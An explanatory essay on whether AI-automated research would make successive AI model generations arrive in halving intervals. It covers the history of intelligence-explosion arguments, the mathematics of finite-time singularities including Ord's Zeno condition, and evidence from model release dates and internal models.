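# Would AI-driven research make each AI generation arrive in half the time of the last?

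## The claim and where it comes from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build their successors, which then take over the work of building the next generation. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, and the leading laboratories say that full recursive self-improvement is near, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Many people who follow the field expect it to speed up progress. The theory is that each generation of AI builds a better successor, and does so faster than the last generation did, as the futurist Ramez Naam summarizes it in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay of September 2026 that argues against it.

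Under the halving schedule, each generation takes half as long to produce as the one before. Generation time is the time from when one system starts work to when its successor does. If the first generation took 8 months, to pick a figure purely for illustration, the second would take 4 months and the third 2.

| Generation | Time to produce it | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months |
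| 2 | 4 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 2 months | 14 months |
| 4 | 1 month | 15 months |
| 7 | about 4 days | 15.9 months |
| 10 | about 11 hours | 15.98 months |

The total never passes 16 months, however many generations follow. The time left before that limit always equals the length of the generation just finished, so each new generation takes half of the remaining time.

Someone can take the schedule seriously without believing in the eleven-hour generation. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that he is not sure whether anyone working on such models expects the infinity in them to happen. Proponents typically expect the mathematics to fit for a while and then stop fitting. So the claim they typically defend is that the halving holds for a few generations. Even that would be a big change, because three generations would take 14 months (8,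 4 and 2) instead of the 24 they would take at the original pace.

The schedule covers only when each generation arrives, not how much better it is than the last, and ten generations of trivial improvements would not amount to much.

### What building a model involves

The systems in question are mostly large language models, neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer's computers process an enormous collection of text and adjust the parameters until the network is good at predicting what comes next. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant or agent, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to good scores more likely.

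The tasks take work to make. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) describes data companies that hire an expert in, say, cross-border leveraged buyouts to design a simulated office, with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI laboratories buy thousands of these environments. Developers then test the model for ability and dangerous behaviour before selling it or using it inside the company. In practice the stages overlap, and developers repeat some of them.

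All of this uses computing power, or compute. Developers need it to train models and run experiments, and they would also need it to run any AI systems that do the research. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. It rises when algorithms, data or training methods improve.

A small example from Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* illustrates the two quantities. In 2019 OpenAI needed 168 hours on 32 chips to train GPT-2, an early language model. In 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a chatbot of about the same ability in three hours on eight chips. He used 24 chip-hours, compared with OpenAI's 5,376. Newer chips account for part of the drop and better software for the rest. Karpathy spent some months cutting the time to just over two hours, then gave the job to an AI agent, which cut it to 1 hour 39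 minutes within a week. The agent picked better starting values for the training run and widened the stretch of text that the network attends to. Karpathy said that none of this was novel, but he had missed it.

The research that AI would take over at a large laboratory consists of many jobs. In Mint's list, some people work on theory and others turn it into code. Systems engineers make a method that worked on a toy model run at full scale. Others look for new training data or ways to generate it, and safety teams check what comes out of training. Much of the work is connecting software from different suppliers, debugging, and adjusting the settings of a run until the result looks solid. Some of it is not technical, such as negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes the core of the job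 as a cycle in which engineers write code, design experiments, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

An AI system might be excellent at the first of these and poor at the last.

### Machines that design machines

The idea is much older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

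In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that this process would repeat. If people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any they could design. Since people designed the first machine, this second machine would be more intelligent than the first, and the same reasoning would then apply to it.

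That reasoning contains no timetable. Each machine in Good's chain could take ten years longer to design than the last, and intelligence would still increase. To argue that progress would also speed up, someone had to explain how a better machine shortens the wait for the next.

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of how machines can learn from data, did so two decades later in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He began with the price of computing, which he took to halve about every four years, and assumed that this rate depends on how many computer scientists are at work. If artificial computer scientists joined the human ones in equal numbers, there would be twice as many researchers and the price would halve in two years instead of four. The same money would then buy more artificial researchers, who would bring the price down even faster.

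He wrote this as two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, with 1 as its starting size; x the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1; and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A·c.

In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the money buys. In the second, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community, with A set to 0.1733 so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years. Growth in either quantity therefore speeds up growth in the other. For any positive level of spending, c reaches infinity in a finite time: 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. An R of 1 is very heavy spending, enough at starting prices to buy the equivalent of the entire human community in a year.

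Solomonoff also estimated the cost. He guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, which he treated as equivalent to the field of computer science, would cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to 100 million. From then on, spending ten million dollars a year would lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 years. He did not believe the infinity would happen, and wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. He most doubted that the cost of computing would keep falling forever, since the fall had so far depended on one radically new technology after another. He did think it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold over those 11 years.

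He added in an afterthought that he had probably been too cautious in counting a machine with n times the capacity as n researchers. He expected the machine to produce much more than n researchers would, because its parts would have rapid access to everything in one another, while human scientists share ideas through the narrow channel of speech.

### The series 2, 1, ½

Later writers credit Solomonoff with a neater argument than the one he published. His equations have the number of researchers growing, but the version Ord gives as Solomonoff's toy model has them getting faster, which makes it easy to see why each AI generation would arrive in half the time of the last.

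The argument starts from Moore's law, the long-observed pattern that computing power doubles every couple of years. Suppose that one doubling takes human designers two years of work, and that they are then replaced by AI systems of equal ability, which run on the computers they design.

- The first doubling takes two years, as before, and at the end of it the researchers think twice as fast.
- The next doubling needs another two years' worth of work. Researchers at double speed get through that in one calendar year.
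- They now run at four times the original speed, and the following doubling takes six months.

The intervals are 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, which add up to 4 years. This is the halving schedule with a different first interval.

Each interval equals the work required for the next step divided by the speed of whoever does it. Speed doubles every time, so the intervals halve, *provided that the amount of work stays the same*. If each doubling took twice as much work as the one before, the two effects would cancel and every interval would last two years. If it took three times as much, the intervals would grow.

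Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave the series of halving times the form in which it spread. In November 1996 he argued on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, that smarter beings can invent still smarter ones and that everything therefore goes to infinity. Robin Hanson, then at Caltech, immediately raised the objection that this depends on how the difficulty of getting smarter scales with intelligence. The difficulty might rise so fast that smarter beings take longer over each improvement, and Hanson said too little was known to rule that out. Yudkowsky (1996) replied that no such knowledge was needed because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". He reasoned that computer power doubles every two years of work as the researchers experience it, so once AI researchers matched human ones, each doubling would take half as long as the last and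 computer power would go to infinity in four years.

This doesn't really answer Hanson. It avoids the question of how hard it is to become smarter by assuming that each doubling of *speed* will always take the same two years of work, which is the same kind of assumption about a different task. Ord notes that Moore's law has in fact needed increasing amounts of labour and capital to keep going. Eugene Leitl (1996), another member of the list, objected to the premise on engineering grounds. He thought hardware was already close to saturation and memory bandwidth was hardly improving, and he expected progress to come in jumps, with waits between them.

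Two days after his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". Laurel Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduced a passage that gives the whole series: speed doubles two years after AI reaches human equivalence, again one year later, and then after six months, three months and one and a half months. Yudkowsky used the trend in computing speed and an estimate of the brain's processing power to predict that computers would match the brain's processing power in 2021. By 2010 the web page was labelled "obsolete", according to Chalmers, and in later work Yudkowsky endorsed neither the date nor the argument from hardware trends.

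Chalmers distinguished an *intelligence explosion*, in which each machine is smarter than the last, from a *speed explosion*, in which each machine does the same thinking in less time. Good's chain is the first kind, and the series 2, 1, ½ is the second. Either could happen without the other. Chalmers also combined them in an example. If every two years of subjective work yield a machine that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and this goes on indefinitely, then infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years. In that example, the time between generations shrinks because of the added speed alone, not the added intelligence.

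### How little growth is enough

The series seems to depend on an exact doubling at every step. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to find out how far he could weaken that assumption.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers. He began with the generous assumption that each added piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. If people do the research at a steady pace, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, which is ordinary Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, dW/dt = V, and the solution is V = 1/(time remaining before a fixed date). Speed doubles whenever the time remaining halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. This is the continuous version of Yudkowsky's series.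 Mathematicians call the end point a finite-time singularity because V passes every finite level before the fixed date. Moravec still found a singularity when he assumed that people kept working at their steady pace while computers gradually overtook them.

He thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing stock of it takes computing power. So he tried making speed grow more slowly with knowledge to see whether the singularity would disappear. When speed was merely proportional to knowledge, V = W, it did, and growth was exponential. But V = W², which grows far more slowly than e^W, still produced a singularity. He described this case as one in which the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

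Four years later, Moravec (2003) covered most of the cases between those two in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. If a quantity x follows dx/dt = x^p and p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and x never reaches infinity. If p is even slightly above 1, x reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 1 unit when p is 2, 10 units when p is 1.1 and 100 units when p is 1.01. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before when p is 2 and about 7 per cent less time when p is 1.1, and in both cases the doubling times add up to a finite total. Moravec also found a narrow range of cases in between, such as dx/dt = x(1 + log x), where x grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

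Exact halving is therefore one of many accelerating schedules, and generation times can add up to a finite total even if they shrink much more slowly. Progress can accelerate without generation times following anything like the sequence 8, 4, 2, so showing that they will not halve does not rule out acceleration.

### From faster chips to better models

The series that Yudkowsky and Moravec worked with is about hardware. It is close to certain that a researcher who runs on a chip gets twice as much thinking done when the chip is twice as fast, but producing the faster chip is difficult. Ord's list of obstacles includes the growing labour and capital required, the ultimate physical limits, and the practical limits on how quickly anyone can manufacture a new generation of chips, especially by a novel method.

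It also matters that the researcher runs on the chip. Yudkowsky returned to this in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by asking how much Intel's progress would slow if its engineers had to use computers from 1998. He did not think progress would fall all the way back to the 1998 pace. Faster computers give human engineers better tools but don't speed up their brains.

By then several people in this debate no longer saw hardware as the main obstacle. Chalmers thought the biggest bottleneck to AI was finding the right algorithms. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, described AI as primarily a software problem that required new insight and that Moore's law would not solve.

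The present-day argument also builds on software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or builds more chip factories. The software loop has the shortest delays because a better training method needs no new factory, and the improved model can run on chips that the company already owns. Even this loop can take several forms. In Ord's examples, AI might make pretraining quicker, make the resulting model more capable, fine-tune its own parameters, or improve the program that gives the model tools and instructions.

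So the loop now runs faster, and the unit of progress is a whole new model rather than a doubling of chip speed. But the argument has lost its one nearly certain link. A new model may write much better code and be only slightly better at choosing which experiment to run. The series 2, 1, ½ doesn't show how such uneven gains would affect the pace of research, so that has to be measured.

The case for the halving schedule, as it stands today, needs three premises.

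1. **Humans leave the loop.** AI systems take over all the work of AI research and development, a state known as full automation, so that the pace no longer depends on how fast people work.
2. **Faster research shortens the whole cycle.** When the research goes twice as fast, the time from one system starting work to its successor starting work falls by about half, including the training runs and the tests.
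3. **Each generation improves research enough to halve the next interval.** Every new system does the work of producing its successor twice as fast as its predecessor could have done, after allowing for any rise in difficulty.

Most popular accounts attribute the acceleration to the first premise. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that things get faster as AI does more of the work, because AI is so much faster than people. Tom Davidson of Forethought, in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, estimates that the top human researchers behind today's biggest innovations may number only in the double digits, whereas a company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. But replacing slow researchers with fast ones happens only once, so it could shorten the generation time a great deal and then leave it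 at the new level. For the interval to keep halving, each system has to be a better researcher than the one that built it, by a wide enough margin every time. That is the third premise, and Hanson's 1996 objection applies fully to it.

Some acceleration can also come well before full automation. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported in May that design cycles were getting shorter even though people were still in the loop. But the cycle can't keep halving if people remain a necessary step in it. In Moravec's equations, human work doesn't slow progress because it is simply added to the computers' work. If a person must approve each training run, however, the whole loop waits for the approval, and that wait doesn't shrink when the models improve.

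The same is true of anything else in the cycle that takes a fixed amount of time, which is why the third premise needs the second. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. If every generation included that delay, the time per generation could fall from 8 months to 4 but not then to 2, however good the researchers had become.

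## What counts as a generation, and which interval has to shrink

The halving schedule is a claim about generation time, which outsiders cannot observe directly. They can observe the release interval, the time between two public launches by one company. Research on AI progress often uses a third quantity, the doubling time, which is how long a chosen measure of capability or efficiency takes to double. Any one of these can shrink while the others stay the same.

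### Generation time and doubling time

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord takes the term "generation time" from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In an epidemic, it is the average time between one person catching the disease and the people they infect catching it. Suppose each patient infects four others after six days. The generation time is then six days, but the doubling time is only three, because new cases quadruple every six days.

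For AI, Ord writes the relation as

D = T / log₂(gain),

where D is the doubling time, T is the generation time, and the gain is the factor by which capability rises over that generation. A company can therefore shorten its doubling time by going round the loop faster or by getting more out of each trip.

Take a company that needs exactly six months for every generation but makes a bigger improvement each time:

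| Generation | Time to produce it | Gain over the last one | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2-fold | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4-fold | 3 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 16-fold | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 256-fold | about 3 weeks |

The doubling time halves at every step, as in the series 2, 1, ½, but the generation time stays at six months. After two years the company's AI is 32,768 times as capable as at the start, on whatever scale the company uses, and the fifth generation will still take six months. Capability growth would accelerate dramatically, but the generations would not follow the halving schedule.

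Generations can also arrive more often without progress speeding up. If the generation time fell from six months to three while the gain per generation fell from 4-fold to 2-fold, the halving schedule would hold for that step, but the doubling time would stay at three months.

Doubling times also depend on the scale used to measure capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly linearly over time. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. On that measure, the programs have improved exponentially, with a steady doubling time. Nobody has settled which kind of scale is right for AI capability in general. Generation time avoids the choice of scale because it is measured from only two dates, although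 someone still has to decide when a new generation has begun.

### Launches since GPT-3

The simplest way to decide is to trust the companies' numbering and count a generation whenever the whole number goes up.

| Company | Launches | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 (May 2020), GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-6 (between July and November 2026) | 34, 29, then 11 to 15 |
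| Anthropic | Claude (March 2023), Claude 2 (July 2023), Claude 3 (March 2024), Claude 4 (May 2025), Claude 5 (between April and August 2026) | 4, 8, 14, then 11 to 15 |
| Google | Gemini 1 (December 2023), Gemini 2 (December 2024), Gemini 3 (November 2025), Gemini 4 (by November 2026) | 12, 11, then 12 at most |

Some of the 2026 dates are ranges. GPT-6 followed GPT-5.6. The *Updates* page of METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, lists a pre-launch evaluation of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Claude Mythos 5 was already Anthropic's top public model when Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) appeared on 18 August. GPT-6 and Gemini 4 were both on the market by November, when Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compared them with Anthropic's latest models.

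By this count, none of the three companies has followed a halving schedule. OpenAI's interval barely changed at first and then fell by about half or more. Anthropic's grew from 4 months to 14 and has since stayed at roughly that length, although Anthropic has the best-documented use of AI in its own research. Google has released a new whole-numbered version about once a year.

Counting every major launch as a generation gives a very different result. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) lists the dates of 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven companies launched between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. Anthropic's average gap between launches was 116 days in 2024, 55 days in 2025 and 29 days in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 days over the same periods, while Google's widened in 2026. The average gap across all seven companies fell from 38 days in 2023 to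 8 days in 2026, but much of that drop came from more companies entering the market. If eight companies each launch a model every month or two, a new model appears every four to eight days on average, even though no single company launches that often.

In the Anthropic figures, the gap between launches halved *from one year to the next*, and at 55 days apart there were six or seven launches in 2025. If the gap halved at every launch, it would shrink much faster, falling from 116 days to less than one day in under eight months. Segreto extrapolates the yearly rate instead and projects that Anthropic will reach daily launches around 2031.

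The individual gaps are also much less regular than the averages. After Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic took 75 days to launch Opus 4.1, another 111 to launch Opus 4.5 and another 73 to launch Opus 4.6. It announced Claude Mythos Preview 61 days later. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in 97 days, to GPT-5.2 in another 29 and to GPT-5.3-Codex in another 56. The first two OpenAI gaps alone would show the interval falling by more than two thirds, but the third gap was nearly twice as long as the second.

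### Cutting the same progress into smaller pieces

Suppose a company's models double in capability every six months, with no acceleration. It launches one model after a year, then three more at intervals of six months, three months and six weeks.

| Time since the last launch | Gain over the last launch | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4-fold | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2-fold | 6 months |
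| 3 months | 1.41-fold | 6 months |
| 6 weeks | 1.19-fold | 6 months |

A company can halve the interval between releases each time just by deciding to ship more often. Customers then get each improvement sooner, but the research moves at the same speed as before.

Something like this accounts for part of the real trend. Segreto points out that companies used to save up their improvements for an annual flagship and now launch intermediate versions as well. A company can make that change only once. To keep shortening the gap without making each launch trivial, it needs something else, such as faster training runs or research that automates itself. Segreto therefore looks for shorter gaps together with a steady gain per launch.

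The launches of early 2026 seemed to meet that standard. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than its predecessor at real-world tasks carried out as an agent, and that Mythos Preview followed with striking hacking abilities. On AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress at the earlier rate. It came two months after Opus 4.6, or three months if, as Todd says in a footnote, one allows another month for a full release. The apparent speed-up is threefold with the first end point and twofold with the second.

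A much better model can arrive soon after the last one without the researchers having become any faster. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as the previous model, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of compute on it and so got future progress early, which it couldn't repeat every two months. Todd also thought the gain might be a fluke, since it was a single data point.

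### Deciding when a new generation has begun

For the halving schedule, a new generation begins when a system that AI helped to build takes over the research from the system before it. Companies choose version numbers for marketing, so a new version isn't necessarily a new generation. Most launches since 2020 don't meet this definition. GPT-3 can have done very little of the work on GPT-4, so the 34 months between them measure how long people took. That interval is a reasonable baseline, but it is not the first interval in a series where AI does the building.

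The test is fairly clear for point releases, the versions with numbers like 4.6 or 5.2. A developer can make one by giving an existing pretrained network more post-training. It counts as a generation if it is a better researcher and the company's staff and AI agents switch to it, however small the change in its number. A release that only writes more pleasantly doesn't count. A single pretrained network could go through several generations this way, each quicker to produce than one that needs new pretraining, because the most expensive stage is already done.

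A new pretraining run does not by itself reliably mark a new generation, even though the developer starts again with a fresh network. The new network's gains may come from a larger budget, as Mythos Preview's possibly did, and it may do no research until post-training has made it useful. The developer may also have begun planning the run before the current research system existed.

Companies also sell several products at about the same time. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out together in November 2026, but they are the same underlying model and so count as at most one generation. Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, according to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview, and *Over eight months of progress in two*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.7 did not advance the frontier. Counting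 every launch would add a very short interval between those two models, even though the later one was weaker.

A weaker model can still matter to research if it needs less compute, because a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can run more copies of it. For some work, the extra copies may help more than the extra ability of a larger model. So a model could increase the total amount of research done without raising the best benchmark score. Whether it counts as a generation depends on whether the laboratory hands the work over to it.

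### Better tools and continuous training

A developer can also keep the model unchanged and improve the program that gives it tools and instructions, usually called a harness or scaffold. A better harness can count as a new generation, since the model and its tools do the research together. If an AI agent rewrites its own harness overnight and works better the next morning, the loop has taken less than a day.

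Todd describes an internal survey of 18 Anthropic researchers about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffolding, and none of the 18 thought this possible for Opus 4.6. If those four were right, the company could have turned an assistant into a replacement for a junior employee without training or launching a new model.

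The effect of better AI tools is hard to separate from the effect of people getting used to them. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. It attributes the increase to stronger models, better tooling, and staff who had learned to use the models and moved towards work where the models help most. A change in how people work is not a new generation of AI, but it may make the next model arrive sooner. Part of any shortening in generation time can therefore come from outside the loop, and that part will run out once people have adapted.

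The idea of a generation fits worst when a company retrains its model continuously. If a developer updates its model every night with whatever its researchers have found, the system changes slightly each day and has no distinct generations. It therefore has no generation time in the strict sense, but it can still have a doubling time, which requires only a measure of capability that rises over time.

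Ord offers two ways to think about such cases. One is the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If they stand 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because that is how long the sound takes to travel between them. The steps are so short that listeners often don't notice them, and a smooth curve describes the result well enough. The other is an equation with a delay in it,

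dA/dt = f(A(t − T)).

Here A is the system's capability, and f is whatever function turns capability into progress. Today's rate of progress depends on the system's capability a time T ago. This delay T corresponds to the generation time, so the halving schedule requires T to keep shrinking. Growth can be faster than exponential even if T stays fixed, as in the example of the company with six-month generations.

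The delay can differ from the time between updates. In the nightly example, suppose an idea takes two months to get from a first experiment to a change the developer trusts enough to include. Improvements arrive every night, but the system that produced each one is two months old. Counting every update as a generation would give a generation time of one day, which is too short by a factor of about sixty.

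A company can also run several of these loops at once, with delays of hours for the harness, perhaps weeks for post-training, and months for a new pretraining run. If AI speeds up the fast loops but not the slow ones, there is no single generation time. The effect on progress then depends on how much of it comes from each loop.

### Three models that nobody could buy

In the second half of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before. The published report lists models that Anthropic had trained but not released. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October.

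These dates are probably a better guide to generation time than launch dates, because a company can start using a model internally as soon as it is good enough. Anthropic's staff were already using its most capable internal model when METR asked them how productive it made them. A public launch may come much later, after the company has tested the model, set a price and found enough chips to serve customers, or held it back over safety concerns. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it seven months later, in March 2023.

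Model 3 is a more recent example of the delay. Thezvi identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3, which puts the public launch between about six weeks and three and a half months after training ended. METR tested an early version, which was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic eventually released.

Launch dates also miss models that a company keeps internal. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速*, a 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists an AECI score of 178.6 for the internal Model 4, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, which were both public. Thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could still have said that there was one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer holds once the internal models are included.

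The completion dates are too coarse to show whether the interval shrank. Taking the middle of each period, the three dates are about six weeks apart and then about a month apart. But the interval grew greatly if Model 2 finished at the end of July, Model 3 in early August and Model 4 in late October, and it shrank greatly if they finished in early July, late September and early October. Three models also give only two intervals, which would be thin evidence even with exact dates.

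The larger problem is that training runs overlap. Suppose each model takes six months from the first design work to the end of training, and the company starts a new one every six weeks. After the first is finished, another follows every six weeks. A model that finishes in mid-July could help with only the second half of the work on the model due in mid-October, because that work began in mid-April. The first successor that the July model could help with from start to finish would not be done until mid-January.

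In this example, projects finish six weeks apart and a full loop takes six months. With enough staff and compute, the company could run twice as many projects in parallel and cut the gap between completions to three weeks, but a full loop would still take six months.

The figure for Anthropic could lie anywhere between those two extremes. A new model can join a project already under way and take over the debugging, the post-training or the tests. How much this shortens the loop depends on which decisions are still open at that point. If the developer fixed the design and the data months earlier, even an excellent researcher can change only the later stages. Models 2, 3 and 4 may also have been parallel projects of different sizes that happened to finish in that order, rather than successors that each helped build the next.

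Working out the generation time requires knowing when each model took over research work, when development of the next one started, and how much of that development the earlier model did. METR had access to a good deal of internal data on how Anthropic builds its models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

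## When shrinking intervals add up to a finite time

Suppose an AI company published the dates on which each of its models took over the research, and the first two generation times were 8 months and 4 months. Those two intervals wouldn't be enough to establish a limit at 16 months, because that would depend on all the later intervals. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought in August 2026, Ord works out exactly when shrinking intervals lead to a finite-time singularity. The answer depends mostly on the generation time, which economists' models of the same process usually leave out.

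### Smooth growth and growth in steps

Those models describe growth with a smooth equation, in which the rate of improvement at any moment depends on the capability A at that same moment:

dA/dt = f(A).

The usual choice for f is a power of A, as in Moravec's dx/dt = x^p. Anyone who uses such a model and finds that progress is faster than exponential has to predict a singularity, because the model allows no faster-than-exponential growth without one.

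Some economic models produce singularities in this way. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) shows that incomes can become infinite in a finite time once machines produce all new ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In that simulation, full automation of software research, with only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years.

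Ord asks how much of this comes from choosing a power of A. For a general f, the time needed for a small gain dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If this total is finite, there is a singularity at t*. For f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the total is 1 unit of time. For f(A) = A log A, which is close to the in-between case that Moravec found, the total is infinite. Ord thinks A log A could describe a population of A AI researchers who each become a little more productive as the population grows, because they learn from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom many people associate with the word "singularity", preferred this form because it doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

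Aghion, Jones and Jones had already named the two outcomes. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. In a single smooth equation, only a narrow range of functions f produces a Type I explosion without a Type II explosion, so a modeller could easily overlook Type I.

A smooth equation also has a less visible assumption built into it, which is that every improvement starts helping with the next one *immediately*. In AI development, an improvement to the training method helps with research only after someone has trained a model with it and put that model to work. Ord therefore replaces the smooth equation with one that moves in steps, where Aₙ is the capability after n generations:

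Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

If f(A) = A², A starts at 1 and time is measured in years, A reaches infinity after exactly one year under the smooth equation. The result is very different if improvements feed back only at intervals, even with the same underlying rate of improvement.

| How often improvements feed back | Capability after one year |
|---|---|
| Continuously | infinite |
| Once a month | 6.9 |
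| Once a year | 2 |

The yearly version goes on to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the four years after that. The number of digits roughly doubles every year, so capability grows much faster than exponentially, but it is still finite on every date. As long as the steps have a fixed length, capability stays finite for any choice of f, because only finitely many steps fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

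### The theorem and its proof

A singularity becomes possible again if the steps get shorter. Let Tₙ be the time that generation n takes to produce. Generation n then arrives at time T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ. Ord proves that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for a singularity: the generation times must have a finite sum, and capability must grow without bound. In symbols,

A(t) has a singularity ⇔ ΣTₙ < ∞ and Aₙ → ∞.

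He calls the condition on the generation times the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. He calls the other condition the *boundlessness condition*.

- If the generation times have no finite sum, then only finitely many generations arrive before any given date. Each has a finite capability, so capability on that date is finite.
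- If capability stays below some bound, it can't reach infinity, however many generations arrive.
- If both conditions hold, call the total time t∞ and pick any level of capability, however high. Some generation passes that level, because capability grows without bound. That generation arrives before t∞, because the generations after it also take some time. Capability therefore passes every finite level before t∞.

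The condition that capability grows without bound is easy to meet. Capability can rise by 1 unit each generation, or by only 1/n units in generation n, since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum. The condition fails only if the gains shrink quickly. If they halve along with the intervals, from 1 unit to ½ to ¼ and so on, infinitely many generations would arrive within 16 months but add only 2 units of capability in total.

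The Zeno condition is much harder to meet, and large gains can't make up for missing it. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the generation time falls as 1/n and every generation multiplies A by 2^A, yet there is no singularity. In the second, the generation time falls only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and generation n adds only 1/n to A, but there is a singularity. So the company in the previous section, with six-month generations and ever larger gains, could not reach a singularity even though its doubling time was approaching zero.

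The conclusion also holds in Ord's equation with a delay, which doesn't require distinct generations. For example, if the delay is fixed at six months, capability over the next six months depends only on values from the past six, which are all finite, so it stays finite too. The same applies to each six months after that. Ord finds that this version can produce a singularity only if the delay shrinks towards zero fast enough.

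Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences reached a similar conclusion with a separate model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). In the model, a small extra improvement in an AI system leads to better research, which produces a further improvement. If the further improvement is larger than the first, the process amplifies itself. Adding researchers or chips can speed up the amplification, but only to a point, because the extra gain can't multiply again until there is a successor system. If each improvement produces another twice as large and each cycle takes six months, the extra gain doubles at most once every six months, even with unlimited research effort.

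The theorem is little more than a fact about adding up series, but it is useful for showing which assumption a forecast of infinite capability depends on. A smooth model assumes instant feedback, so anyone who derives a singularity from one still has to explain how the real loop could become arbitrarily short. Ord thinks the loop is highly unlikely to get that short, because each kind of loop probably has some minimum time.

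### Four series that start at eight months

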